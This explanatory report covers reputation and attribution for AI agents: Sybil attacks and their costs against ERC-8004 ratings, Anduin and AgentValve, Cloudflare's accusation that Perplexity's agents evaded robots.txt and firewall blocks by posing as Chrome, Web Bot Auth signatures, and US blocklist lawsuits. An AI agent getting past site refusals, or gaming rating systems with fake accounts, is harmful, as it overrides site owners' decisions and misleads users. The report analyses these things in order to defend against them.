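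The researchers also want each rating to refer to a payment or task that the registry can verify. Until that is practical, the registry could at least show how many of an agent's ratings have evidence behind them. Requiring a verified payment would rule out ratings from people who never paid, but an owner could still pay their own agent and lose only the fees. Scores built from payments are open to the same trick.

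Another recommendation is to make influence more expensive as the value at stake rises, for example by requiring a deposit that reviewers lose if a dispute goes against them, though somebody then has to judge the disputes. AgentBond, whose developers described it on the *ERC-8004* forum, requires a deposit for the agent instead and pays it to the client if the agent fails. Three reviewers settle disputes by majority vote. An owner could still inflate their agent's score by posting a deposit, hiring the agent themselves and approving the work, although the developers say that nobody can fake the scores because every data point is a blockchain transaction.

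*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, 2026) presents a separate rating system called Cairn that asks reviewers for evidence, gives old ratings less weight and treats scores based on few ratings cautiously. A simple way to be cautious is to add one imaginary good rating and one imaginary bad one to every agent's record. One real good rating then gives a score of 2/3 instead of 100%, and an agent needs eight to reach 90%. This is sensible for small samples, but eight false ratings on Base would cost about two cents, so the evidence requirement has to be the main defense against cheats.

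*AgentValve* (2026) instead uses the trust that existing participants have extended to one another. If honest agents are willing to risk a total of $50 on an attacker's accounts, the attacker can't raise that limit by creating 1,000 more accounts that vouch for each other, because no honest agent trusts the new accounts. The drawback is that honest newcomers also start with nobody to vouch for them.

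### What had changed by December 2026

Xiong and colleagues reported their findings to the Ethereum team behind the standard and revised the paper after the team replied. No revised feedback registry seems to have appeared by early December. The validation registry was still missing from the main networks in mid-year, when *ERC-8004* forum participants were discussing how it should combine several validators' results. Base's *ERC-8004 Agent Registry* lists only the identity and feedback registries, and 0G Labs (2026) announced the same two for its blockchain in July.

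A companion standard, *ERC-8126* (Cronian and Johnson, 2026), defines a common way for verification companies to examine an ERC-8004 agent's code, website and wallet, among other things. These checks could tell a deployer more than an average rating does, if the deployer trusts the company doing them. Two more draft standards for agents joined Ethereum's repository in October, but they cover group decisions and discovery, not ratings, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum Repository Adds Two Draft Proposals for AI Agent Standards* (2026).

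Registrations have grown quickly. In October the dashboard ASPERN counted 941,317, but only 22% of them had a readable description file. ASPERN may cover more blockchains than Xiong and colleagues did, so the two totals aren't directly comparable. There seems to be no equally thorough count of the ratings since May, and *AgentValve*, which also appeared in October, still used Xiong and colleagues' figures.

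## Anduin: rating providers by who pays them

ERC-8004 relies on ratings written by clients, and false ratings cost almost nothing to write. In November, *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposed using payment records instead to rate providers, meaning anyone who sells agents a service such as a data feed. A buyer's agent would trust an unfamiliar provider more if some of that provider's customers also pay providers the agent already uses.

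The records come from x402. When an agent requests a paid service, the server replies with a price, and the agent repeats the request with a signed authorisation to take the money. An intermediary called a facilitator then submits the payment to a blockchain, where anyone can see who paid whom and how much.

Ramji and colleagues did the work at Circle, the company that issues USDC, the digital dollar used for most x402 payments. Circle also offers payment tools for agents, so it would gain if payment histories became more useful. Outsiders can check the proofs and the payments, so Circle's interest probably matters most in the choice of attacks to test.

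### Following payments from one buyer

Anduin starts from the buyer who wants the rating. It doesn't simply count customers or income, because owners can pay their own providers from fake accounts.

Anduin represents payments as a graph that links each buyer to every provider it paid in the last 90 days. The size of each link is the amount paid. Suppose buyer A paid provider P $10, and buyer B paid P $6 and provider Q $8. A has never dealt with Q, but the graph connects them through P and B. The smallest link on that route, B's $6 payment to P, limits the route, so A's rating of Q is $6.

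When several routes connect A to Q, Anduin uses maximum flow. If each link were a water pipe that could carry only as much as the amount paid, the maximum flow would be the most water that could run from A to Q at once.

Now suppose the owner of a worthless provider, R, creates a false buyer. The false buyer pays P $1 and pays R $1,000, which goes back to the owner. The route from A to R has links of $10, $1 and $1,000, so A's rating of R is only $1. Splitting the dollar among 100 false buyers doesn't help, since each can then pass on only one cent. To match Q's rating, the owner has to pay P $6 and can't get it back.

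Ramji and colleagues prove this in general. If an attacker spends m dollars at honest providers that a buyer already uses, the attacker's own provider can't get a rating above m from that buyer, however many false accounts the attacker has. Every route to the attacker's provider has to pass through those payments, so the total flow to it can't exceed m. The proof assumes that the attacker owns none of the buyer's current providers and that no honest buyer has paid the attacker's provider.

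The rating also differs from buyer to buyer. A buyer who has never paid P gives R no credit for the false buyer's dollar, so an attacker has to spend money at providers that each targeted buyer uses.

### Why a single score for everyone fails

There is a theoretical reason for giving each buyer its own ratings. In 2005, Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved that no symmetric reputation system can stop attackers from using false accounts to improve their rank. A system is symmetric if an account's score depends only on the pattern of links around it, and not on which accounts are linked. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) notes that this theorem concerns global scores, which are the same for everyone.

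For example, an attacker could build a false copy of the entire network. Every honest account would then have a false twin with the same pattern of links. A symmetric system has to give both the same score, so the attacker would own an account tied for the top rating. According to Loiseau's *Network Economics* (2016), the theorem holds even if the attacker can add only one account, and it applies to PageRank, Google's original method of ranking web pages.

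A system can avoid the theorem's result by treating some accounts as special. *Sybil-Resistant Service Discovery for Agent Economies* (Shi and Joo, 2025) ranks x402 services by passing reputation along payments from addresses with known reputations. A service with a few well-regarded customers can then outrank one with many unknown customers. But somebody has to set the starting reputations, and everyone else depends on that choice. Anduin treats the buyer's own account as special, and nobody else can fake payments from it.

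Rating providers from a personal viewpoint doesn't by itself stop attackers from using false accounts to raise their own ratings. Cheng and Friedman set two further conditions for ratings based on routes. Roughly, adding accounts to a route must not increase the trust it carries, and splitting a route among several accounts must not increase the total trust. Maximum flow meets both conditions, so false accounts can't raise an attacker's own rating.

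Stannat and colleagues say maximum flow also protects rank, but Loiseau says it doesn't. A small example supports Loiseau. Suppose a buyer trusts X for $5 and Y for $1, and X trusts Y for $5. The buyer's ratings are then $5 for X and $6 for Y. If X splits into two accounts, one can keep the buyer's trust while the other keeps the link to Y. Trust no longer reaches Y through X, so Y's rating falls to $1, below the $5 of X's first account.

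This trick doesn't work against payments already on a blockchain, because the attacker can't move them to another account. Adding a payment also never lowers anyone's rating in Anduin, so there is no direct equivalent of the false zeros that made sabotage cheap in ERC-8004.

Anduin does share another weakness of maximum flow, which Stannat and colleagues and *MeritRank* (2022) both describe. An attacker can create many false identities and get the full rating for each. The false buyer who paid P $1 could pay 50 worthless providers instead of one, and buyer A would rate each of them at $1. Ramji and colleagues' limit applies to each provider separately, not to all together. An attacker who had paid enough to reach first place could fill the rest of the top ten for little more than transaction fees.

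### Three versions of the rating

Post, Shah and Mislove had already applied maximum flow to fraud prevention in *Bazaar* (2011), which proposed that an online marketplace flag a purchase if the flow between buyer and seller was less than the price. They simulated this on 90 days of sales in five categories of eBay's British site and found that it would have flagged over £164,000 worth of auctions that later received negative feedback.

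A marketplace using Bazaar needs only a yes or no for each sale, but an agent using Anduin has to choose among hundreds of providers. Maximum flow is poor at this because a provider's rating can't exceed what the buyer has spent. Popular providers all reach that limit, and 78% of the buyers in Anduin's test saw tied ratings for providers.

Ramji and colleagues therefore added two versions with looser limits. The difference appears when the earlier example includes another buyer, C, who paid P $15 and Q $20.

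| Version | How it treats buyer A's $10 at P | A's rating of Q |
|---|---|---|
| Flow | B and C share it | $10 |
| Sum | B and C can each use up to $10, and their results are added | $6 + $10 = $16 |
| Amplified | It counts twice, because two buyers link P to Q, and B and C share the $20 | $20 |

### What the test measured

The data cover 66 million x402 payments, worth $6.1 million, on 16 blockchains over the 157 days ending August 26, 2026. The median payment was one cent. Ramji and colleagues computed ratings from the 90 days ending June 21, then checked whether the ratings predicted the first new provider that each buyer paid in the next 30 days.

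The test covered only 813 of the 136,646 buyers. Only 3,656 buyers paid anyone in those 30 days, and most of them didn't try a suitable new provider. Most providers couldn't get a rating either, because the test excluded those with fewer than two buyers in the 90-day period. That left 3,649 of the 50,390 providers in the full data. A typical buyer could rate about 380 of them, and no buyer could rate more than 747.

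The researchers then simulated an attack. They added one new provider to the records and gave its owner unlimited false buyers, who could pay the providers that the 813 buyers already used. They calculated the least the owner would have to spend to reach a given place in the buyers' rankings. For comparison, they repeated the calculation for collaborative filtering, the "customers who bought this also bought" method. Here, that method counts how many buyers with a shared provider have paid the new one.

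| Method | Ranked the buyer's next provider first | Cost of first place for all 813 buyers | Cost of a top-25 place for all 813 buyers | Cost of first place for the largest buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborative filtering | 23.2% | $358 | $50 | $1.86 |
| Anduin, flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 | $289 |
| Anduin, sum | 20.0% | $4,330 | $494 | $289 |
| Anduin, amplified | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 | $291 |

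The amplified version predicted buyers' choices about as well as collaborative filtering, and manipulating it cost 23 times as much. The $8,259 is 20% of the $41,331 that the 813 buyers had spent in the 90 days. Getting a provider into the top 25 cost only 11 times as much, and that position may be enough for a manipulator if an agent compares several providers before choosing.

The 20% figure is also an average over buyers who spent very different amounts. The largest had spent $12,612, and reaching first place in its ranking cost only 2.3% of that. An attacker who diverted 3% of this buyer's spending over the next three months would make a profit, if the worthless service cost nothing to run. The true cost could be lower, because the attacker's payments to honest providers buy real services, which it may be able to use or resell.

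### Attacks outside the test

The simulated attacker never owned a provider that the targeted buyers already used. Suppose buyer A once paid $5 to a provider whose owner is dishonest. The owner can create 100 false buyers and have each pay $5 to that provider and $5 to a second, worthless provider. The owner gets all the money back. In the flow version, A's rating of the worthless provider is at most $5, because A spent only $5. But the sum and amplified versions count A's $5 once for each false buyer, so the rating reaches $500. At the 1.7 cents per payment that Ramji and colleagues assume, the 200 payments cost $3.40 in fees.

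The amplified version has a similar problem once a dishonest provider has one genuine customer. Suppose A paid P $10, and an honest buyer paid $100 to P and $100 to the dishonest provider. A's rating of the dishonest provider is $10. Nine false buyers could then each pay one cent to P and one cent to the dishonest provider. Ten buyers would then link the two providers, so A's $10 would count ten times and the rating would rise to $100. The attacker would spend about 40 cents, including fees. In the sum version, the same payments would add only nine cents to the rating.

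Each example breaks one of the proof's assumptions, so neither contradicts it. But a cheat can easily break these assumptions by selling an honest service for a few weeks first. Post and colleagues describe one eBay fraudster who opened 260 accounts, invented positive feedback and stole over $717,000 from more than 5,000 people. The version that did best in the simulation may therefore be the wrong choice against a patient attacker. The flow version resists such an attacker better, but it ranked the right provider first for only about one buyer in 20.

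### How much of the payment record is trade

In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined 137 million x402 payments on Base, worth $44.1 million, over the 280 days to June 23. They found that 21% of the payments, carrying 54% of the money, went from a wallet to itself or circulated within a closed group. Another 64% of the payments stayed within groups of linked wallets. Ling and colleagues don't call those fake, because a company that manages wallets for its customers can produce the same pattern. Only $187,861 demonstrably reached a service listed in the main x402 catalogue.

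False payments don't affect an honest buyer's ratings unless a route connects them to that buyer's providers. They are a bigger problem for the test. Ramji and colleagues removed payments from an address to itself, but they don't describe checking whether different addresses had the same owner. If one company runs 50 wallets that all try the same services in the same order, it is easy to predict what the last will do from the first 49. The 813 buyers may therefore represent far fewer independent customers, and both Anduin and collaborative filtering may predict real customers' choices less well than the table suggests.

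Facilitators usually pay the transaction fees, too. Ling and colleagues estimate that fees for all 137 million payments totaled about $355,583, or a quarter of a cent each. Lower fees barely help the attacker in Anduin's simulation, who has to spend real money at honest providers, but they make the attacks with recycled money even cheaper.

### Being paid and doing good work

A payment shows that a buyer wanted a service but doesn't show whether the service was good. The buyer has to authorise an x402 payment before seeing the result, so even victims of fraud add to the fraudster's record. In Anduin's data, 51% of buyer-provider pairs had only one payment between them. Some of those buyers may have needed the service only once and others may have regretted the purchase, but Anduin counts both the same way. When Anduin measures links in dollars, a provider can also gain more trust by charging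 more.

Repeat business is better evidence than the amount spent. When Ramji and colleagues counted the days on which a buyer had paid a provider, the amplified version ranked the right provider first for 25.5% of buyers, its best result. They left this measure out of the attack tests because they couldn't put a dollar value on waiting. Even repeat customers can miss the harm that most concerns a deployer. The malicious weather server in the MoltThreats instructions could supply correct forecasts every day while stealing its customers' access keys.

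Ramji and colleagues compare rating systems and give Anduin full marks for providing a quality signal, but they give a ranking by number of customers only partial credit because it measures popularity. Anduin also measures popularity, but among buyers with similar suppliers, which is probably more informative because those buyers are likely to have similar needs. However, the test measures only which provider a buyer paid next, not whether the buyer was satisfied.

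The lack of negative ratings also means that an honest buyer who loses money cannot lower the provider's rating and can only stop paying. The buyer's earlier payment keeps counting for up to 90 days. If many agents follow the ratings in the meantime, their payments become new evidence in the provider's favour.

### AgentValve: limiting the loss

*AgentValve*, the October proposal based on trust between participants, assumes that some well-rated providers will cheat and limits how much they can take at once. Each agent extends a certain amount of trust to others, and a payment goes ahead only if enough unused trust connects the buyer to the provider. The system then reserves that trust until the buyer reports how the job went, an idea from Bazaar. A good report releases the trust and adds a direct link from the buyer to the provider, while a bad one uses up the trust permanently.

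Suppose honest agents extend a total of $20 of trust to a cheat's accounts. In Anduin, that trust can support high ratings for 50 worthless providers. AgentValve limits the honest agents' money at risk to $20 at any time, across all 50 providers combined. This limit held in tests with up to 10,000 false accounts, while the potential loss under two ordinary global scores grew in proportion to the number of accounts.

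The $20 limit restricts losses at any one moment but not the total over time. If a buyer doesn't report a theft before the deadline, the system releases the trust and the cheat can use it again. If victims report one theft in ten, a cheat can use each dollar of trust for ten thefts on average before losing it, so the limit would allow about $200 of losses. Like Anduin, AgentValve is therefore weakest against harm that buyers don't notice.

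Malicious buyers can also use false complaints to destroy trust between honest agents. They have to pay honest agents first, and the damage they can do depends on the maximum route length. If that is six steps, each dollar they pay can destroy at most $5 of trust. Sabotage therefore costs more than in ERC-8004, but a determined rival might still find it worthwhile.

The system would also refuse many honest payments today. In a graph of 1,055 accounts built from Ethereum transactions, 44% of sampled payments had too little trust behind them on any route. Half of the payments went through with the loosest limits tested. In a simulated network with many more links, nearly all did. Approving a common payment costs about 4 to 21 cents, which is reasonable for a $50 job but far too much for the one-cent purchases typical of x402.

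### Buyers and providers with no history

A buyer who has never paid anyone gets no ratings from Anduin. Ramji and colleagues suggest that new buyers start with a curated list of providers. One payment produces the first ratings, but these all depend on the customers of a single provider, so a bad first choice can distort all later ratings.

New providers have to win their first customers without a rating. They could advertise or offer low prices. They could also do what the simulated attacker did, paying the providers that likely customers use and then paying themselves. This would in effect be a way to advertise to those customers, at the attack costs shown in the table. An honest start-up that did this would look the same as a fraud in the payment record.

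Post and colleagues offer newcomers two other ways in. Friends can vouch for them and lose some of their own trust if the newcomer cheats, or newcomers can leave a deposit with the marketplace and get it back later if they behave. AgentValve charges new providers a nonrefundable fee and gives them the same amount of trust in return. Someone who pays $20 to enter can take at most $20 at once, which removes the easy profit from opening new accounts. Honest newcomers pay the fee too, much like the dues in Friedman and Resnick's game. The trust comes from a set of accounts that the system's founders choose, so the network is open to anyone but depends on a few parties at the start.

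### What a payment history reveals

Anduin needs a public record of who pays whom, and that record can be sensitive. If a law firm's agent starts paying for data on a company, the payments may reveal which case the firm is working on. Using several addresses gives limited protection because outsiders can often link them. Ling and colleagues did this by looking for shared funders.

Attackers can use the same record to look up which buyers spend the most and which providers they use, and then calculate the cheapest way to the top of those buyers' rankings. Ramji and colleagues used public data to calculate that reaching the top of the largest buyer's rankings would cost $291.

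When several agents share one wallet, Anduin mixes up their needs, so Ramji and colleagues suggest giving each agent its own account or marking which agent made each payment. That would make the ratings more accurate, but it would also show outsiders what each agent does. A buyer could hide its activity by using a new address for every purchase, but Anduin would then treat it as a new buyer each time and have no history to rate anyone from.

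## Cloudflare's accusation against Perplexity: attribution and redress

Every payment in Anduin's data and every ERC-8004 rating comes from an identifiable wallet, so outsiders at least know which account acted. Ordinary web traffic does not reliably show who sent it, which led to a public dispute in August 2025. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for millions of websites, accused the AI search company Perplexity of disguising its software to read sites that had refused it access. Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had blamed it for someone else's traffic.

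### A test with unlisted domains

A website can ask automated visitors to stay away by publishing a robots.txt file, which works only if they comply. It can also set its firewall to block any program that identifies itself by a particular name. Programs give their name in a line called the user agent, but developers can put any name there. Perplexity declares two user agents, PerplexityBot and Perplexity-User.

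In *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*, Corral, Singhal and colleagues report that some Cloudflare customers complained that Perplexity could still get their content after they had disallowed it in robots.txt and blocked its declared crawlers. The complaints didn't prove that Perplexity had visited the sites, because it could have found copies elsewhere. The Cloudflare team therefore bought several new domains that no search engine had indexed and nobody had publicised. They banned all automated visitors in robots.txt, blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers and then asked Perplexity about the domains. Its answers described the content in detail.

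When Cloudflare blocked the declared crawler, its team also saw requests labelled as coming from an ordinary Chrome browser on a Mac. These requests came from addresses outside Perplexity's published ranges, and the addresses and networks kept changing. The team used machine learning and network signals to fingerprint this traffic and counted 3 to 6 million such requests a day across tens of thousands of domains, compared with 20 to 25 million a day in Perplexity's declared traffic. The team concluded that Perplexity was responsible for both.

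Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots. It also added the fingerprint to a rule that all its customers, including those on free plans, can use to block AI crawlers. The accusation was good publicity for that rule, which Cloudflare had been promoting for about a month.

### Perplexity's reply

Perplexity's *Agents or Bots?* (2025) attributed the 3 to 6 million requests to Browserbase, which runs web browsers in the cloud for other companies' software. Perplexity said it used Browserbase only occasionally, for fewer than 45,000 requests a day. It accused Cloudflare of either seeking publicity or making a basic error, and complained that Cloudflare had hidden its methods and declined to answer questions.

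If Perplexity's figure is right, at most 0.75% to 1.5% of the disputed requests were its own, and Cloudflare's estimate was at least 67 times too high. The figure comes from a third party's online copy of Perplexity's reply. Passages in the copy match quotations in Contrary Research's *Debating the Open Internet* (2025), but the figure seems to have no other public source.

Perplexity also argued that it doesn't crawl in the usual sense. A crawler visits millions of pages to build a database, whether or not anyone has asked about them. Perplexity said its agents fetch a page only when a user's question calls for it, use the page to answer, and don't store it or train on it.

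The table separates what the main pieces of evidence support.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity described pages on unlisted domains | Perplexity got content from sites that had refused it | Who ran the browser, and how often this happened |
| Answers became vaguer when Cloudflare blocked the undeclared requests | Some of those requests were supplying Perplexity | What share of them were |
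| ChatGPT stopped when it met the same restrictions | An AI assistant can respect a refusal | Anything about Perplexity's traffic |
| 3 to 6 million requests a day matched a fingerprint | A lot of traffic looked alike | How much of it was Perplexity's |
| Perplexity said it sent under 45,000 requests a day through Browserbase | Perplexity sent some requests through an outside service | Whether the number is right |

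The evidence that Perplexity got past the refusals is good, because hardly anyone else knew the test domains existed. Perplexity's reply doesn't mention those domains. If Browserbase fetched the pages, it presumably did so at Perplexity's request, so using a contractor is a weak defence.

However, the test can't show that Perplexity was crawling. Someone at Cloudflare had to ask about each domain, so each visit was the kind of user-requested fetch that Perplexity defends. Perplexity points out that Google also has fetchers that ignore robots.txt when a user requests a page. That is a reasonable argument about robots.txt, but it doesn't justify getting around a firewall. Site owners had blocked Perplexity-User, and retrying under Chrome's name overrides that decision no matter who wanted the page. Perplexity's best answer is that the user could have opened the same page in Chrome and that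 Cloudflare shouldn't decide which tools people may use to read the web, a disagreement that more traffic data wouldn't resolve.

### How to test the traffic estimate

Cloudflare could have easily tested its estimate of the undeclared traffic by opening a Browserbase account, fetching one of its own pages and checking whether the request matched the fingerprint. A match would have shown that the fingerprint also picked up other Browserbase customers. Corral and colleagues don't describe a check like this.

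Cloudflare could also have traced individual requests by serving the page with a different random code each time. If Perplexity's answer repeated a code, the request that received that code must have supplied the answer, whoever ran the browser. This would have been excellent evidence about the test requests, but it wouldn't have shown who sent the millions of others.

Browserbase was in the best position to settle the matter, since it presumably knew how many requests it had made for Perplexity. Its undated statement, *Billions of agents, one internet*, gives no count and neither confirms nor denies Perplexity's account. It argues that agents should identify themselves but will do so only if websites don't punish them for it.

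If Perplexity's account is correct, the mistake also hurt people Cloudflare never named. Browserbase says hundreds of enterprises use its service. Cloudflare's new rule could have mistaken their requests for Perplexity's and blocked them, and a company that didn't know about the fingerprint would have had trouble working out why. Some sites would have blocked this traffic anyway, because Cloudflare's existing system already recognised it as automated.

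Neither company seems to have published the records that would settle the dispute, and there is no public sign that Cloudflare has put Perplexity back on its list. Attribution has probably become harder. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) reports that the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser appears to request pages from the user's own computer and identify itself as Chrome. Such requests reach a website from a home internet address and look like a person browsing.

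### What a signed request proves

An honest agent can make itself easier to identify by signing its requests. The main proposal for this is Web Bot Auth, which Cloudflare already recommended in its post about Perplexity. Meunier, of Cloudflare, and Major, of Google, set out the current draft in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026).

The agent's operator creates a pair of keys, keeps the private key secret and publishes the public one at a web address. For each request, the agent uses the private key to sign a short text that includes the name of the site it is visiting, the address of the public key, and when the signature was made and will expire. The site fetches the public key and uses it to check the signature. Someone who merely copies Perplexity's name into a request can't produce a valid signature for Perplexity's address.

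A valid signature shows that someone holding a key published at that address signed the text. It doesn't show who runs the agent, whether it is harmless or whether it has permission to read the page. An operator with a bad record can abandon its address and start again at another, like a player in Friedman and Resnick's game who can change names freely.

The draft requires the signature to cover the site's name but not the particular page. If the page is left out, anyone who sees the request, including the site owner, can attach its signature to a request for a different page on the same site until the signature expires, which Meunier and Major recommend should happen within 24 hours. Such a signature is therefore poor evidence that an agent asked for a forbidden page. An agent can fix this by also signing the page's path, but someone could still send the same signed request many times and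 make the agent look far busier than it was.

A careless site could attribute a request with a valid signature to the wrong company. Suppose an attacker publishes a key at its own address and sends a signed request, so the site saves the key. The attacker then signs a second request with the same key but gives Perplexity's address. If the site looks up saved keys only by their identifiers, it will find the attacker's key, accept the signature and record the request as Perplexity's. Perplexity would have no way to notice, because the site never contacts Perplexity's address. Meunier and Major therefore require sites to check that the key belongs to the address given.

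Signing wouldn't have revealed who sent the disputed requests, because software posing as Chrome has no reason to sign. The draft warns that a missing signature is no evidence that a sender is automated, human or hiding something. Perplexity also couldn't have cleared itself by signing its declared traffic, since that wouldn't prove it sent nothing else.

Signatures could have helped if both Perplexity and Browserbase had used them. In one of the draft's examples, an agent signs a request and the remote browser that fetches the page adds its own signature. With both signatures, Cloudflare could have counted Browserbase's requests for Perplexity separately from those for other customers, and compared the total with 45,000. But this works only if the agent signs every request, including any its operator might want to hide.

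Adoption of request signatures is still limited. Elimelech reports in *web-bot-auth* that by May 2026 OpenAI was signing requests from its Operator agent and Google was experimenting with signatures for one of its own agents. Cloudflare, Amazon's web firewall and the hosting company Vercel could check the signatures. There seem to be no public figures for the share of agent traffic that is signed, but Meunier and Major wrote in September that most web requests are unsigned. Their working group had planned to submit its specifications for approval by the end of April, but the protocol was still a draft on September 1.

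### A $11.7 million judgment that became $3

Perplexity responded publicly to Cloudflare's accusation. Other companies have sued over labels or listings, and three American disputes show how courts have handled such claims.

The oldest of the three concerns Spamhaus, a British nonprofit that lists the addresses of known spammers. Internet providers use the list to block email. After Spamhaus listed e360, an email marketing company in Illinois, the company sued it in 2006 for defamation and interference with its business. Spamhaus answered the suit, then withdrew its answer and stopped defending itself. The court entered a default judgment, so e360 won without having to prove that the listing was wrong. The court awarded the company $11,715,000 based on its owner's account.

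Spamhaus then changed its mind and appealed. The appeals court upheld the default judgment but sent the damages back for a proper inquiry, according to FindLaw's summary of *e360 Insight v. The Spamhaus Project* (2007). e360 raised its claim to $135 million but missed deadlines, and the trial judge excluded most of its evidence as a penalty. The judge awarded $27,002, which the Seventh Circuit cut to $3 in *e360 Insight, et al v. Spamhaus Project* (2011) because e360 had calculated its lost revenue instead of its lost profit.

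No court decided whether e360 sent spam or whether Spamhaus was entitled to list it, so the case was not a ruling in favour of blocklists. A lawyer writing for CircleID (2010) thought that Spamhaus had a good defence under section 230 of the Communications Decency Act but lost the chance to use it because of the case's procedural problems.

### The freedom to block

Section 230 protects a company that gives people the technical means to block material that the company or its users consider obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable". Congress was mainly thinking of parents who wanted to keep pornography away from their children. In *Zango Inc v. Kaspersky Lab Inc* (2009), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, applied the same protection to security software.

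Zango offered free videos and games to people who installed its software and agreed to see advertisements. Kaspersky's product classified the software as adware and blocked it. Zango complained that users who clicked "allow" still couldn't install it. The court held that Kaspersky was immune even if that was true, because an unhappy customer could switch to another security product.

Zango had failed to argue in time that its software wasn't "objectionable", so the court didn't decide how freely a company may apply that word. Judge Fisher agreed with the result but worried that a company might secretly block its competitors. Users who didn't know about the blocking would have no reason to switch. The same could easily happen with an agent that silently skips a blocked skill or website, because its user sees only the options that remain.

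The situation Fisher had described reached the same court, the Ninth Circuit, in *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc* (2019). Enigma and Malwarebytes sell competing security software and had gone eight years without blocking each other's products. In late 2016 Malwarebytes widened its definition of a "potentially unwanted program" and began blocking Enigma's two most popular products. Malwarebytes said that Enigma scared people into buying its software, while Enigma said that Malwarebytes was blocking the products to take its customers.

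The judges held, two to one, that section 230 doesn't protect blocking meant to harm a competitor. They ruled only that Enigma had alleged this motive and could continue with its case, not that Malwarebytes had it. The dissenting judge objected that the law contains no exception for competitors. Goldman notes in *As Expected, Malwarebytes Defeats Enigma’s Lawsuit Without Section 230’s Help* that the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. *Zango* still protects makers of blocking software in the western states, unless they block a rival for competitive reasons.

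### When a label becomes a statement of fact

Losing immunity doesn't make a company liable, and Enigma still had to show that the labels could be false. The trial court decided that they were only opinions and dismissed the case again. The Ninth Circuit partly disagreed in *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc* (2023), again by two votes to one. The majority held that when a security company calls a competitor's software "malicious" or a "threat", customers can reasonably take that as a claim that the software is malware, which is either true or false. It found "potentially unwanted program" too vague to be a factual claim.

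The dissenting judge thought all three terms were opinions and warned that the decision would discourage security companies from flagging dangerous programs. That concern is fair, because reviewers can disagree even after reading a skill in full, as the study of 359 flagged skills found. But a company that profits from finding threats also has a reason to flag too many programs. Goldman strongly criticises the rulings in *This Case Keeps Wrecking Internet Law*, but acknowledges that Malwarebytes might sell more by rating its competitors' programs as threats.

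The case went back to the Northern District of California, where the judge refused to dismiss the remaining claims (*Enigma Software Group USA LLC v. Malwarebytes Inc*, order of June 6, 2024). Tushnet (2024) explains in *Is a free trial version “commercial speech”?* that the labels could count as advertising partly because they appeared in a free trial beside an "Upgrade Now" button. Malwarebytes argued that reasonable users would understand the words because it had published its definitions and criteria. The judge said this wasn't enough to end the case, because Enigma alleged that hundreds of customers had complained and that some had cancelled their orders.

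This ruling, the latest available, doesn't decide whether the labels were false or whether Malwarebytes acted in bad faith. By then, Enigma had spent more than seven years in court without an answer to either question. For most developers whose skills are wrongly labelled, the only realistic remedy is an appeal to the marketplace.

The 2023 decision also gives companies an incentive to use vague labels. "Potentially unwanted" is safer for the company than "malicious", but it is less clear and gives a deployer very little information. Describing what the software did avoids most of this problem. "This skill sent an access key to an outside address" is more useful than either label, and its publisher can defend it with a log.

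### What to record before passing on an accusation

A deployer who warns others about a skill usually doesn't sell a competing one, so a false-advertising claim is probably a smaller risk than a defamation claim. In the United States, another part of section 230 says that a user of an online service isn't treated as the publisher of information someone else provided. A deployer who forwards a feed entry unchanged may therefore have protection that it would lose by rewriting the entry as its own verdict. The U.S. law on sharing cyber threat indicators may also help in some cases, but other countries have different rules.

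Whatever the law is, it helps to keep records that separate what the deployer observed from what it inferred. An illustrative record of Cloudflare's test might state that the firewall refused a request from Perplexity-User for a page at 14:02:10, that a request from an unlisted address fetched the page under Chrome's name two seconds later, and that Perplexity's answer then repeated a code that appeared only in that copy. This supports the claim that Perplexity received the page through an undeclared request. It is not evidence about 3 million other requests, which would need a separate entry describing how the deployer identified them and how often the method picks up someone else's traffic.

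The deployer should save the original request, including its address, headers and any signature, so that anyone can recheck the accusation a year later. It should also record which parts of the request the signature covered and save the public key it used to check the signature, because the operator may later replace the key.

It is also worth asking the accused for an explanation before publishing, and recording the date and the answer. If asked, Perplexity might have mentioned Browserbase, and Cloudflare could then have tested its fingerprint before making a public estimate. If an agent is stealing keys, the deployer can block it immediately and still hold back the public accusation for a few days. According to Enigma's complaint, in 2018 an affiliated company asked Malwarebytes to explain and reconsider its label, and got neither a formal explanation nor a change.

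A deployer who republishes an accusation should keep its original wording, date and source, and note whether anyone has checked it independently. Ten news stories about Cloudflare's post count as one source. The record should also include the accuser's commercial interest and any reply from the accused.

Finally, the deployer needs a list of everyone who received the accusation. Spamhaus gave its blocklist away online without recording who used it, so it had no direct way to tell users about a mistake. A deployer that sends a warning to 40 partners can send all 40 a correction and ask them to confirm that they have removed the block.
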